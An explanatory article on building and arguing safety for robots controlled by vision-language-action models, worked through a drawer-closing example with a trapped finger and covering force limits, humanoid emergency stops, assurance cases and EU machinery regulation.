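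*Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) describes two possible reactions to contact for an arm with a touch-sensitive covering. The first stops every joint and lets the arm continue once the contact disappears. At the drawer, the arm itself maintains the contact, so it could wait forever. The second moves the arm away from the point of contact, but the right direction depends on the kind of contact. In *SafePR* (2025), a robot whose platform is carried by several jointed legs retracts after an ordinary collision but opens up the leg when a body part is caught in it.

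For the drawer, the safe direction is back along the runners. If the arm has a stiffness of 50 newtons per millimetre, as assumed earlier, it has to retreat about 3.6 millimetres to reduce the force on the finger to 5 newtons, which is the friction in the runners. This takes about a third of a second at 10 millimetres a second. A gripper that only pushes on the drawer front cannot remove the last 5 newtons, but one that holds the handle could pull the drawer open. The engineer should keep the retreat short and slow, because somebody else may be standing behind the arm.

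Stopping can also be harmful when there is no contact. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A rule against hot objects near children would make the robot stop while still holding the pan. The paper suggests that the robot should instead slow down, keep a metre away from the child rather than the usual 30 centimetres, and put the pan down farther away. The robot should stop only if it cannot keep that distance.

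### The fail-passive gap

A two-legged robot has a more basic problem, because its safe state is balanced standing, which depends on its sensors, computer and motors. Machinery standards generally assume that a machine is safe once its power is off, but a walking humanoid that loses power falls over and may hit someone. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this mismatch the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

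Ding and colleagues built a conventional safety system around a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, to find out how much of a humanoid's emergency stop existing standards can cover. The robot carried a small cube between two stations. A light curtain, which detects anyone crossing a plane of light beams, guarded the open side of a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. A safety controller sent the stop command to the robot by radio.

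Ding and colleagues compared this with a Siemens emergency stop for ordinary machines, which has an estimated 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours. Two switches that cut the power account for 1.45 of these. In the humanoid cell, a radio message and the manufacturer's balancing program replace those switches. Nobody has established a failure rate for this replacement, so the failure rate of the whole stop is unknown. They therefore do not claim that the humanoid meets the standard, and they found no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids.

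They did put together a time budget, partly from data sheets and settings and partly from measurements:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms |
| Radio message arrives | 30–39 ms, with a cut-off at 192 ms |
| Robot processes the message | 5–20 ms |
| Robot reaches a balanced stand | 300–1,000 ms |

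Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, which matches the sum if the radio message takes 39 milliseconds. If the message takes as long as the cut-off allows, the total is about 1.27 seconds. ISO 13855, the standard for placing such light curtains, assumes that people walk at 1.6 metres a second. At that speed, a person would cover about 1.8 metres in the shorter time and 2 metres in the longer one, more than the short side of the cell. The robot may also be walking towards the person.

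In 12 trials, Ding and colleagues interrupted communication in four different ways, and the robot came to a balanced stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. That is encouraging, but with only 12 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence). They left the stopping distances and the rate of needless stops to a later study.

Braking too hard can make a humanoid robot fall, so a faster stop is not always safer. A humanoid standing on one leg usually has to finish its step before it can stand still. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict whether a stop would succeed from the robot's current state. They ran the stopping program in a simulator from each of a set of recorded states, and labelled a state unsafe if the robot fell or hit something. The robot can use this prediction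 to begin stopping while a safe stop is still possible.

On five new runs of a real G1, the monitor recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states and 70.0% of the safe ones. In simulation, the typical unsafe case was an upper-body collision while the legs stood still. The stopping program moves the arms to a standard posture regardless of what is around them. A humanoid closing the drawer would need a different program that first takes the pressure off the drawer front.

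At its most cautious setting, the monitor recognised over 99% of unsafe states in simulation but only 62% of safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that the first figure satisfies SIL 2, a reliability grade for safety functions. The argument is weak because the share of simulated states recognised does not measure the rate of dangerous failures in use. Ding and two colleagues worked on both papers, and in the later one they concede that such a monitor does not by itself provide a certifiable figure.

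Manufacturers are working on part of the problem. Robotics 24/7's *Automate 2026* (2026) reports that, according to NVIDIA, Agility is building NVIDIA's safety computer and software into the system that detects people around Agility's humanoid, Digit. The G1's onboard computer has no safety rating, which is one of the gaps Ding and colleagues list, and a safety-rated computer would close it. A robot that detects people reliably may still be unable to stop without falling.

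### How quickly a reading loses its value

When a signal is lost, its last reading usually stays in memory while the scene changes, so the robot has to give that reading less weight as it ages. How quickly the weight should fall depends on what could have changed since the reading was taken. If a gap is closing on a trapped finger at 10 millimetres a second, the force rises by 750 newtons a second, so a force reading that is 40 milliseconds old may be 30 newtons too low. ISO 13855 assumes that a reaching hand moves at 2 metres a second, so the hand may be 20 centimetres closer to the gap than it appears in an image 100 milliseconds old.

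Spoken permission expires quickly. If the worker says "my hands are clear" with a hand 30 centimetres from the drawer, the hand can reach the gap in 150 milliseconds, probably before the recognition program has finished. A warning such as "Wait, my finger is in there" should last much longer, until the worker withdraws the warning or a clear view of the gap shows that the finger has gone.

AEGIS, a robot controller described in August 2026, applies this idea to the verdicts of a vision-language model. The model looks at camera images of the workspace and counts the human hands. If it finds one, the arm freezes. If it finds only an object, the arm may go around it. Between verdicts, the controller adjusts its belief p that the obstacle is a person:

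p = p₀ + (p₁ − p₀) × e^(−t/T)

Here p₁ is the belief just after the latest verdict, p₀ is a cautious default, t is the age of the verdict and T sets how quickly its influence fades. The controller multiplies p by the extra distance required around a person, then adds the obstacle's size, a small clearance, an allowance for reaction time and a fixed buffer. The sum is the radius of the zone that the tool may not enter.

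For illustration, suppose an "object" verdict lowers p to 0.05, the default p is 0.6, T is one second and the full extra margin for a person is 250 millimetres. The extra margin is then about 13 millimetres when the verdict is fresh, 67 after half a second and 131 after two seconds.

The developers compared AEGIS with two simpler rules. One treats every obstacle as a person, and the other relies fully on the latest verdict until the next one arrives. They used 250 randomised runs of a simple simulation in which the tool was only a moving point. With the first rule, the tool never got past a stationary obstacle. With the second, it got past the obstacle but hit some hands that reached in quickly. With AEGIS, it got past the obstacle every time and hit no hands.

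Part of that advantage came from the fixed buffer, which the other rules did not have. In a second comparison, a confirmed object turned into a person between verdicts. AEGIS was significantly safer than trusting the latest verdict when neither had a buffer, but the difference practically disappeared when both had the same one. Treating everything as a person was safest in this case, because the person eventually left and waiting had no downside.

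In tests on a real arm that had to carry an object past a box, the cautious rule kept the arm still whenever it detected the box. The trusting rule finished all six of its runs, but in one of them the tool ended up inside the detected outline of the box. The camera program had lost track of the box for four control cycles, and the rule's small radius left no room for the error. AEGIS stayed outside the outline in all three of its runs and finished two. In the third, the box was too close to the destination for it to put the object down. These runs are too few to show whether the wider radius prevented a similar accident or whether no dropout came at a bad moment.

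AEGIS also has flaws that anyone copying the idea should fix. The controller counts a verdict's age from when the model finishes, not from when the camera took the image, so every verdict is older than its recorded age. If the model's answer contains no recognisable number, the program treats it as "no hands". The mathematical guarantee of separation did not hold on the real arm, because it required a buffer of about 46 millimetres and the arm had only 12 millimetres.

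The formula also wrongly shrinks the margin after a hand has been detected, because p falls back towards the default as the "person" verdict ages. At the drawer, the camera may show a hand entering the gap just before the gripper blocks the view. The robot should then assume that the hand is still there until the camera shows it leaving. A new "no hands" verdict would be even worse than an ageing "person" verdict, because it would be accurate for the image even though the gripper was hiding a finger. Ageing only protects against old evidence, so a current image that doesn't show the gap needs the separate "unknown" label recommended earlier.

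### Whether a remark may change a limit

A simple rule for the colleague's "push harder" is that language may tighten a safety limit but never loosen it. For a force limit, the program that enforces it can use

F(limit) = the smaller of F(approved) and F(requested)

A request can lower the force limit but cannot raise it above the approved value. If the approved limit is 140 newtons, a request for 50 lowers it to 50 and a request for 300 leaves it at 140. The main reason for this rule is that mishearing "gently" as "go on" could injure someone, whereas the opposite error wastes only a few seconds. The rule also removes the need to judge who is speaking, whether the person is right and whether the VLA has interpreted the request correctly.

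This rule fits naturally into Kim and colleagues' "action gate", which checks every command just before it reaches the motors, however the plan was made. An instruction in words can still add restrictions that engineers did not foresee. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) uses a vision-language model to judge whether a scene violates a restriction given in words, and suggests using these judgements to train a filter. This could cover instructions such as "don't topple the stack", which are hard to express as a distance or a force.

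However, it is not always obvious what counts as tightening. Obeying "Don't move" would keep a clamped finger clamped, even though the command sounds cautious. The robot should therefore treat the command as a ban on pushing and still complete the retreat.

A more serious objection is that a robot that could only become gentler would be useless for some therapy and care. A person being massaged may reasonably ask for firmer pressure, and a patient may need more force to stretch a stiff shoulder. The user might also have to start every session at the highest force limit to have it available, which is less safe than starting low.

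Engineers can approve several modes in advance. For a massage robot, they might test a gentle mode at up to 30 newtons and a firm one at up to 60, each for a particular tool and part of the body. "Firmer, please" then selects the firm mode, and no request can raise the force above 60 newtons.

This reply changes the rule somewhat, since the patient's request raises the limit that applies at that moment. But language still cannot create a limit that nobody has tested. The approval also has to state who may ask for more force, because the patient can feel the pressure and consent to more, whereas the colleague at the bench is asking for more force on somebody else's finger. Tracking people's positions is not enough to make this distinction. Mahmoud and colleagues (2025) note that a robot that only registers where a person stands cannot tell an onlooker from someone working with it.

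The robot could also have a mode for stuck drawers that allows a harder push only while both people at the bench hold down buttons with both hands, well away from the drawer. The instruction "push harder" could start the procedure, but the evidence that no hand is in the gap would have to come from the buttons.

### Separate modules or safer training

The action gate is a separate module around the learned controller. Other researchers want to train safe behaviour into the VLA itself, and the two groups disagree about how much protection each approach can offer.

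Kim and colleagues argue that training alone cannot create a barrier that the model is unable to bypass. If a trained model meets something unfamiliar and issues a dangerous command, nothing stops that command from reaching the motors. Catastrophes are also rare in training data, so the model learns least about the most important cases. A separate module can be tested on its own and updated without retraining the VLA. They base their argument on design principles and other researchers' work, and report no experiments of their own.

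The best argument for training is that a module that runs after the VLA can only correct or block the actions the VLA proposes. Suppose the VLA always pushes the drawer with the gripper in front of the gap. A force limit can interrupt each push, but it will not teach the robot to push from the side, where the camera could see the finger. *SafeDojo* (2026) similarly argues that safeguards added during operation do not train the model on the later consequences of its actions. Its method estimates those consequences during training with a network that predicts future images.

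SafeVLA, an early method of this kind, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions and learns from scores. Methods of this family typically maximise

reward − λ × (average cost − budget)

where the cost measures unsafe behaviour and λ rises as long as the average cost exceeds the budget. The weakness lies in the word "average". If the cost is the force above the permitted limit and the budget is 0.1 newtons per closing, then 999 gentle closings and one that exceeds the limit by 100 newtons satisfy it exactly.

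*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) is designed to avoid this trade-off by learning which states still leave a way to avoid failure. Within that region the model trains for its task, and near the edge it trains to get back to safety. Across five benchmarks, the method cut the accumulated safety cost by 57% on average and raised the success rate by 0.13 compared with SafeVLA. So safer training need not make a robot worse at its job. But the safety scores came from a vision-language model, and such a model would probably give a good score when the closing gripper hides the finger.

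Results from simulated driving are also mixed. In *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), adding safety scores from images cut the catastrophe rate from 31.6% to 19.4% in the test with the densest traffic. In another test, none of the scores rose before a collision, and adding them had almost no effect on training.

These methods reduce unsafe behaviour considerably, but far too much remains for them to be the only protection. They are also expensive. Li and colleagues note in their survey of VLA safety that trials on real robots cost a lot and that unsafe exploration, unlike a chatbot's bad answer, can do physical damage. *VLSA* (2025) argues for a separate layer partly because such a layer needs no retraining and can treat a limit as a hard constraint.

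Kim and colleagues acknowledge that if a module is a large pretrained model, it may share training data with the VLA and make the same mistakes. A force threshold running on its own controller does not have this problem, but it cannot detect the danger of handing someone a knife blade first.

The hard force limit that protects a finger belongs in a separate module, and the evidence for training gives no reason to remove it. Training is still worth adding because the module would have to intervene less often. Suppose the VLA would exceed the force limit in one of every 10 closings on a finger, and the module fails in one of every 1,000 such cases. Injuries would then occur in one of every 10,000 closings. If training cut the VLA's failures by 57%, the injury rate would fall to about one in 23,000, provided the module still failed equally rarely in the remaining cases. The engineer should test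 that condition, since a VLA trained with the force stop switched on might learn to push until the stop activates.

### Two computers watching each other

A separate module can break down too. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, address this with two identical small computers that both look for people in camera images and can both stop the robot. They aim at Category 3 of ISO 13849-1, which requires that a single fault must not disable the safety function. A language model helps to turn the text of the standard into a rule while engineers design the system, but it has no part in the decisions during operation. The resulting rule is

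distance to the person ≥ highest relative speed × signal delay + 1.5 × braking distance

The robot stops if the distance falls below this minimum and slows down at a somewhat greater distance. The two computers work independently, so neither has to wait for the other. They exchange regular heartbeat signals and measure each other's supply voltages.

Over 10,000 cycles in three scenes, the average delay from image to decision was 35 to 40 milliseconds, and the longest was 58. Huang and colleagues call the longest one the worst case, but a measured maximum does not rule out a longer delay later. They also caused four kinds of fault on purpose:

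| Fault | Time to detect | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Neural-network chip hangs | 2 ms | 0.3 s |
| Supply voltage drops | 38 ms | 40 s |
| Signs of life stop | 52 ms | 40 s |
| Sensor fails | 2,010 ms | 1.2 s |

The researchers chose the two-second wait for sensor faults so that brief interruptions would not stop the robot. If the other computer still has a good image, it can protect people in the meantime. If both have lost their image, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 3.2 metres before either computer detects the fault. A 40-second restart also leaves the robot with only one working computer, so a second fault in that time could remove the protection. The engineer could have the robot slow down until both are running again.

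Huang and colleagues present the design as a route towards Category 3 and do not claim full certification. Their tests are evidence that it handles faults in one computer, but much weaker evidence that it handles mistakes both computers make, since both use the same kind of hardware and signal. At the drawer, both could work correctly and still miss the finger behind the gripper. An engineer with money for a second computer would do better to connect it to the wrist sensor and let it back the arm off by itself.

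## The complete safety argument, premise by premise

The drawer robot now has a force stop, a slow last stretch, cross-checks between its signals and a retreat that relieves the pressure. The manufacturer must still write down every step from the evidence to the top claim, so that someone outside the company can check whether these protections together keep the finger safe.

Engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram format from 1998. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes its six elements. Goals are the claims, strategies explain how a claim breaks down into smaller ones, and solutions are the evidence at the bottom of the diagram. The other three record the context of a claim, the assumptions behind it and the justification for a step.

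In the example that Yan and colleagues reproduce, the top goal is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. Its two subgoals are that the engineers have dealt with all identified hazards and that they developed the software to the reliability level those hazards require. The claim that they have identified all the hazards appears in the diagram only as an assumption. This may be reasonable for a press that makes one movement, but for a robot that takes spoken instructions, the claim needs evidence.

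AMLAS, a method from 2021, helps engineers argue that a single machine-learned component is safe. They start from the safety requirements that the rest of the system places on the component, then gather evidence about its training data, training, testing and installation in the system. Engineers could use AMLAS for the program that finds hands in camera images. Applying it to a VLA is harder because someone would first have to write down what the VLA must do for every instruction it may receive.

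### A safety case for a car that takes instructions

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, argue that existing safety cases for self-driving systems miss the hazards that arise when people can tell the car what to do. For example, a car told to reverse might do so without checking for pedestrians. Their method, RAISE, includes two argument patterns, GSN templates with blanks for the details of a particular system. One is used to argue that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other to argue that it accepts safe ones.

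Yu and colleagues applied RAISE to SimLingo, a VLA that drives in the simulator CARLA. They listed five functions, such as processing the camera image properly and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, such as overtaking, reversing or waiting at an intersection. For each situation they worked out what would happen if a function failed, and rated how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. To this ordinary hazard analysis they added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car accepts a safe instruction. The functions became goals in the diagram, and the situations became smaller goals beneath them.

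The case study shows how to build such an argument, but it doesn't measure how often SimLingo rejects a dangerous instruction. SimLingo's only sensor is a camera, so the argument covers images and instructions but not contact force. Yu and colleagues leave inconsistencies between modalities to future work.

Both patterns need changes for the drawer. RAISE requires somebody to label each instruction as safe or dangerous in its context. "Push harder" is safe if the gap is empty and dangerous if a finger is in it, and neither the robot nor the colleague can tell which. The manufacturer therefore can't claim that the robot rejects every dangerous instruction, but it can claim that no instruction, accepted or rejected, will raise the force above the limit.

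The pattern for accepting safe instructions matters more at the drawer than in the simulator. SimLingo has to accept safe instructions to reach its destination without collecting too many penalty points, and Yu and colleagues give safe events no risk rating. But if the worker has a finger in the gap and shouts "pull it back", a robot that refuses prolongs the injury, so the engineer has to rate wrong refusals as hazards too.

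### The top claim and its seven premises

The top claim for the drawer could be that the force on a person stays within the limit for the body part concerned, provided that three conditions hold. The drawer weighs no more than 8 kilograms and has a soft strip along its front edge, the bench is shared by trained adults, and the arm moves at no more than 10 millimetres a second over the last 25 millimetres. For a finger in the gap, the claim means a force of no more than 140 newtons in at least 999 of 1,000 closings, and a drop to 5 newtons within a second.

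To judge whether 999 in 1,000 is enough, the manufacturer needs to know how often fingers get into the gap. Suppose the drawer closes 300 times a day, 250 working days a year, and a finger is in the way once in every 1,000 closings. The drawer would then close on a finger 75 times a year, and the force would exceed the limit about once every 13 years. With 100 such benches in use, the force would exceed the limit seven or eight times a year.

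The claim rests on seven premises:

1. The engineer has found the hazards.
2. For each hazard, some signal shows it in time.
3. The protective function uses that signal.
4. The robot notices contradictions and missing signals.
5. The protections fail together less often than a stated bound.
6. The response reaches a safe state.
7. All of this stays true after updates.

The top claim depends on all seven premises, so small doubts add up. If the engineer is 95% confident in each premise, her confidence that all seven are true could be as low as 65%.

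### Premise 1: finding the hazards

Hazard analysis normally starts from a list of the machine's jobs. When people at the bench can give the arm spoken instructions, that list has no end, so the engineer needs something finite to analyse instead. The arm's movements are a good choice because the arm can only approach, push, hold, grip and retreat.

HAZOP, an older method from the chemical industry, gives a way to search through these movements. A team applies a set of guide words to each step of a process and asks what could go wrong. At the drawer, the guide words can describe how a remark might change a movement:

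| Guide word | What somebody says | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| More | "It sticks, push harder" | A stronger push on a hidden finger |
| No | "Stop", which the recogniser misses | The push continues |
| Reverse | "Shut it again", before the hand is out | A second squeeze |
| Early | "Go ahead", meant for the colleague | The drawer moves while the worker is reaching in |
| Other than | "Close that one" | A different drawer moves where nobody expects it |
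| As well as | "Close it and pass me the knife" | A blade passes close to a hand |

Five movements, six guide words and four states of the gap (clear, hidden, hand visible, already touching) give 120 combinations. The team would need about ten hours to go through them at five minutes each. The team should also repeat the relevant rows for whatever the gripper may be holding, since a movement that is harmless with an empty gripper may be dangerous when the gripper holds a knife.

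Somebody will still say something that the team didn't think of. The engineer can estimate how often by recording real remarks at the bench and sorting them by their effect on the arm. The Good–Turing estimate, a formula from statistics, then gives the chance that the next remark has an effect that is not yet on the list:

chance of a new effect ≈ number of effects seen exactly once / number of remarks

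If four effects each turned up only once among 2,000 remarks, the chance that the next remark has a new effect is about 0.2%. At 50 remarks a day, that means a new effect every ten days or so. The formula assumes that people keep talking as they did during the recording, and they may not after an accident or with a new colleague.

The best reason to doubt this premise is that the worker might make a request nobody has analysed, such as asking the arm to hold the drawer shut while the worker reaches behind the cabinet. The engineer can address this by limiting what the arm may do. Under the European Union's machinery regulation, the control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour must not make it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". A separate program could enforce this by allowing only approved movements, such as pushing along the runners or backing off. An unforeseen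 request would then lead to either a movement that the team has analysed or no movement.

With this restriction, present methods can establish the first premise reasonably well for a drawer. But the restriction also stops the robot from doing things nobody planned for, and that ability is a main reason for using a VLA. No comparable analysis exists yet for a household robot that should do whatever its owner asks.

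### Premise 2: a signal for each hazard

Each hazard on the list needs a signal that reveals it early enough. Some of them have none:

| Hazard | Signal that shows it in time |
|---|---|
| Finger between drawer front and frame | Wrist force, at 10 mm/s and with a soft edge |
| Finger between gripper and drawer front | Wrist force, under the same conditions |
| Somebody behind the retreating arm | A camera that covers that side |
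| Long tool that jams against the frame and springs out | Wrist force, possibly too late |
| Colleague who shoves the stalled drawer by hand | None that the arm could act on |

Where the right-hand column has no good answer, the engineer has to change the design. A lid on the drawer would hold the tools down, and the robot can announce that something may be in the gap. Another camera or microphone would not help with either hazard.

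For the hidden finger, the evidence comes from closings on the dummy, and an assessor could object that real fingers differ from it. All the earlier figures assumed a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. Suppose a bony knuckle is twice as stiff. At 10 millimetres a second, its force rises by 1,500 newtons a second. If the stop triggers at 30 newtons and the arm takes 100 milliseconds to react, the force reaches

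30 + 1,500 × 0.1 + 3 = 183 newtons

where the last 3 newtons come from the braking distance. That is well above the limit. Halving the speed to 5 millimetres a second brings the result down to about 106 newtons, at the cost of another two and a half seconds per closing. The engineer therefore has to choose the stiffest dummy that the operating domain could contain and set the speed for that one.

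Engineers can measure all of this today, so the premise is among the easier ones to support for dangers that involve contact. It fails for any danger that changes none of the robot's signals.

### Premise 3: using the signal

If the assurance case relies on the VLA to stop for a finger, the manufacturer has to run reliance tests, which swap true force readings for recorded ones and compare the peak forces. These tests cover only the situations the engineer tried. If the case relies on a small, separate stop program instead, the manufacturer can get much stronger evidence.

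Yan and colleagues work with RoboChart, a language for describing a robot's control software as a state machine, which is a set of states, such as "pushing" and "retreating", and the events that lead from one to another. A model checker is a program that examines every state the state machine can reach, while testing tries only some of them.

Yan and colleagues' method starts from a requirement in plain language, which an engineer rewrites using fixed templates. Software turns the result into a formal statement and passes it to a suitable tool. FDR checks sequences of events, PRISM calculates probabilities, and Isabelle checks mathematical proofs. More software then adds the outcome to the assurance case as evidence. They tried the method on a robot that removes screws, a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle, a mail delivery robot and a high-voltage controller that could start a fire.

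For the drawer, the requirement could be that whenever the force passes its threshold, the arm leaves the pushing state and does not return to it until somebody confirms the gap is clear. Suppose a programmer added a "listening" state, in which the arm maintains its pressure until a remark ends, but forgot to handle high force there. The engineer could close the drawer on the dummy 3,000 times in silence without the arm entering that state. A model checker would find the sequence that exposes the error: a push, a remark, then rising force.

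But the proof covers only the state machine, which describes the program's logic. If the force sensor restarts during a push and then reads 30 newtons too low, the proof still holds, but the finger takes 30 newtons more than the sensor reports. The engineer therefore also needs the dummy tests, which cover the sensor, the motors and the drawer. Together, the proof and the tests support the premise well for a simple force stop. A VLA has no short list of states to check, so the engineer has only the tests to support the premise.

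### Premise 4: noticing contradictions and gaps

The engineer can support this premise by causing faults on purpose. Each of the three signals can be missing, frozen, late or wrong, which makes 12 faults. Testing each fault at 25 drawer positions takes 300 closings, or about 50 minutes.

The robot does not need to detect every small error. The residual check described earlier detects force readings that are off by at least 9 newtons. An error just below that goes undetected and delays the stop by about 9 newtons, so the force on the finger reaches about 116 newtons instead of 107, which is still below the 140-newton limit. The claim therefore needs to cover only faults large enough to use up the remaining margin. The engineer can calculate which faults these are and then test them.

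A finger that can be mistaken for a sticking drawer is a more serious problem for this premise. The force rises too early, so the check does detect a contradiction, but the colleague's remark suggests a harmless cause. A program that combines all its signals might therefore discount the contradiction and continue. The best solution is to make the unexpected force trigger the retreat whatever its cause, and to prevent any other signal from cancelling it. The robot then doesn't have to distinguish a finger from a swollen runner, though it will leave some sticking drawers open.

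Present methods easily detect lost and frozen signals. They are much less reliable at working out which of two conflicting signals is right, so the safety argument should not depend on their ability to do that.

### Premise 5: how often the protections fail

The speed cap and the force stop protect the hidden finger only if both work. The camera can't help, because the gripper blocks its view. Without the cap, the force stop comes too late, and even a slow drawer crushes the finger if the stop fails. The risk is therefore at most the sum of their failure rates. If each fails in one of 1,000 closings on a finger, the finger is at risk in up to two of 1,000. Multiplying the rates would give one in a million, which is too low by a factor of up to 2,000.

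The sum holds however the failures are related, because a shared cause can only make the two fail in the same closings and so reduce the total. The engineer can also skip the sum and test both at once. About 3,000 closings on the dummy without a peak above the limit support the top claim's 999 in 1,000.

To go far beyond that, the robot needs a real second protection, such as a pressure-sensitive strip on the drawer's edge that stops the arm by itself. The argument then depends again on the two protections failing independently. The engineer can disconnect the wrist sensor and test the strip alone, then do the reverse, but an assessor can always ask about a shared cause of failure that nobody has listed. For example, both devices might send their signals through one safety controller. Separate controllers would address that possibility, but other shared causes could remain.

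A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM does not remove the difficulty. Suppose the robot tries a stalled drawer three times, and its protections fail once in 1,000 pushes on a finger. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.999³ ≈ 0.003

if the pushes are independent. If the cause is a wrongly set zero point, all three pushes will fail together. PRISM calculates correctly in both cases, but the engineer has to tell it which one applies.

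This premise has the weakest support of the seven when the bound is strict. Tests can establish a bound near one in 1,000 within a working day. For a bound of one in a million, the manufacturer has to rely largely on an analysis of causes, and nobody can prove that analysis is complete.

### Premise 6: reaching a safe state

The evidence here is the force on the dummy in the seconds after each stop, including stops caused by a power cut during a push.

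The machinery regulation seems to allow a powered retreat. It requires the machine to cut power to the motors after a normal stop, but it also permits an operational stop that leaves the power on, provided that the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition. Emergency stop devices must, where necessary, trigger or permit "certain safeguard movements", and backing off a trapped finger appears to be one. The regulation also requires that a power failure not lead to a hazardous situation, so an arm whose brakes lock it against the finger when the power fails would be hard to defend.

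A small battery could power one retreat, which takes about a third of a second, or the manufacturer could fit a brake release that the worker can reach with the free hand. Both are ordinary engineering. Present methods support this premise well for an arm bolted to a bench, but not for a walking humanoid, because nobody has established how often its balancing program fails during a stop.

### Premise 7: staying true after updates

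The first six premises describe one version of the robot. A month later, the manufacturer may have retrained the VLA, the workshop may have changed the gripper and the runners may have worn. Each change affects a different part of the argument:

| Change | What the engineer has to check again |
|---|---|
| New VLA weights | Every claim that relies on what the VLA does |
| New gripper | What the camera can see, the weight correction for the force sensor, the retreat |
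| Heavier drawers | Peak force on the dummy |
| New speech recogniser | Missed "stop" commands, remarks with unforeseen effects |
| Cabinet moved | Where the slow stretch begins |

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to keep track of this. Goals in the GSN diagram carry notes that software can read, such as which assumption a monitor should watch, how much confidence the goal needs and how much new evidence would cost. Monitors check these assumptions while the robot works. If an assumption no longer holds, or confidence in a goal falls below its threshold, the software marks the affected goal as reopened. After an update, an impact analysis sorts the goals into valid, invalid and uncertain. Engineers then plan new proofs, simulations or reviews for the invalid and uncertain goals.

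In the drawer example, the arm's reaction time is a useful assumption to monitor. At 100 milliseconds, the force on the finger is about 107 newtons. If a software update slows the reaction to 140 milliseconds, the force rises to about 137 newtons, which is just below the limit, so tests on the dummy would still pass. A monitor that measures the delay at every stop and reopens the claim at 120 milliseconds would give the engineer time to act. The robot also has to respond when the claim reopens, such as by halving its speed, because otherwise it would keep working as before while its safety case listed the claim as open.

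Abeywickrama and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. It slows down when radiation is above a first threshold, and halts to await retrieval when it is above a second. In both cases it ignores operator commands so that nobody can override the protection. An arm that followed these rules would stop on the finger and ignore "pull it back", so a safe state for one robot can be harmful in another.

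So far, they have implemented only the design phase. Their software rewrites part of the argument when the results from PRISM change, but engineers still have to link the results from RoboChart by hand. The monitoring and updating phases are still proposals, so there is no evidence yet that reopening claims while a robot is working makes it safer. Yan and colleagues have automated more of the process. Their method checks a changed design and produces new evidence without manual work, unless the requirements change. They suggest that a self-adapting robot could use this method to reject any change that would break its safety case.

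None of this works for the VLA itself, because retraining may change its behavior in any situation. Repeating 3,000 closings, which test only one of the robot's jobs, takes eight hours on a test rig. That is acceptable for a monthly update but not for an hourly one.

The engineer can avoid most of the repetition by testing the protections against the worst commands they could receive. She replaces the VLA with a program that always commands full speed and full force, and pushes again as soon as the arm backs off. If the force on the dummy stays below 140 newtons in 3,000 such closings, the result should also cover later VLAs that send their commands through the same interface. An assessor may doubt that she has found the worst commands, but that question is narrower than whether a retrained network still behaves well, and a model checker can help settle it.

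The machinery regulation requires the machine to keep a log of new versions of its safety software for five years after each upload. A change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates or increases a risk that calls for certain new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change has to assess the machine's conformity again. An update that the manufacturer planned is not a substantial modification, so the original risk assessment has to cover it. For a VLA that will change every month, this is a strong reason to build the safety argument around protections that stay the same.

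### Who will examine the argument

In the European Union, whether an outside body must assess a product depends partly on whether a safety function uses machine learning. The list in the machinery regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, includes safety components and built-in systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving". For these, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) confirm that this is obligatory. The notified body can examine a sample of the design, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system or check each machine. If machinery is not on the list, the manufacturer assesses it.

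Whether this rule applies to the drawer robot depends on how the finger is protected. If a fixed threshold in a separate controller protects it, the VLA performs no safety function and the rule probably does not apply. If a learned program slows the arm when it detects a hand, the rule might apply. This sensibly rewards manufacturers for keeping their protections simple, but it also means that nobody outside the company may ever check whether the VLA undermines those protections.

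The regulation does not define "self-evolving". On a plain reading, a network whose weights no longer change after training does not evolve. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that such a network may still count, because classification under the regulation depends on what a system can do, not only on when it learns. The European Commission's guide should eventually help, although it will not be binding. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the first four chapters came out in autumn 2026, but in October the editors had not yet agreed on the draft about AI-based safety functions. A manufacturer that wants to sell a learned hand detector in January would be wise to contact a notified body now.

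The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took machinery out of the part of the AI Act whose requirements for high-risk systems apply directly. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers can follow standards made for the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* says manufacturers should benefit from needing only one conformity assessment instead of two.

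Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protections unsettled for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake, with no record that would let the driver or a safety representative find out why. The machinery regulation partly addresses this by requiring machines with self-evolving behaviour to record data on their safety decisions and keep them for a year. But the data serve only to prove conformity when a national authority asks for them, so the driver would still have no right to see them under this rule.

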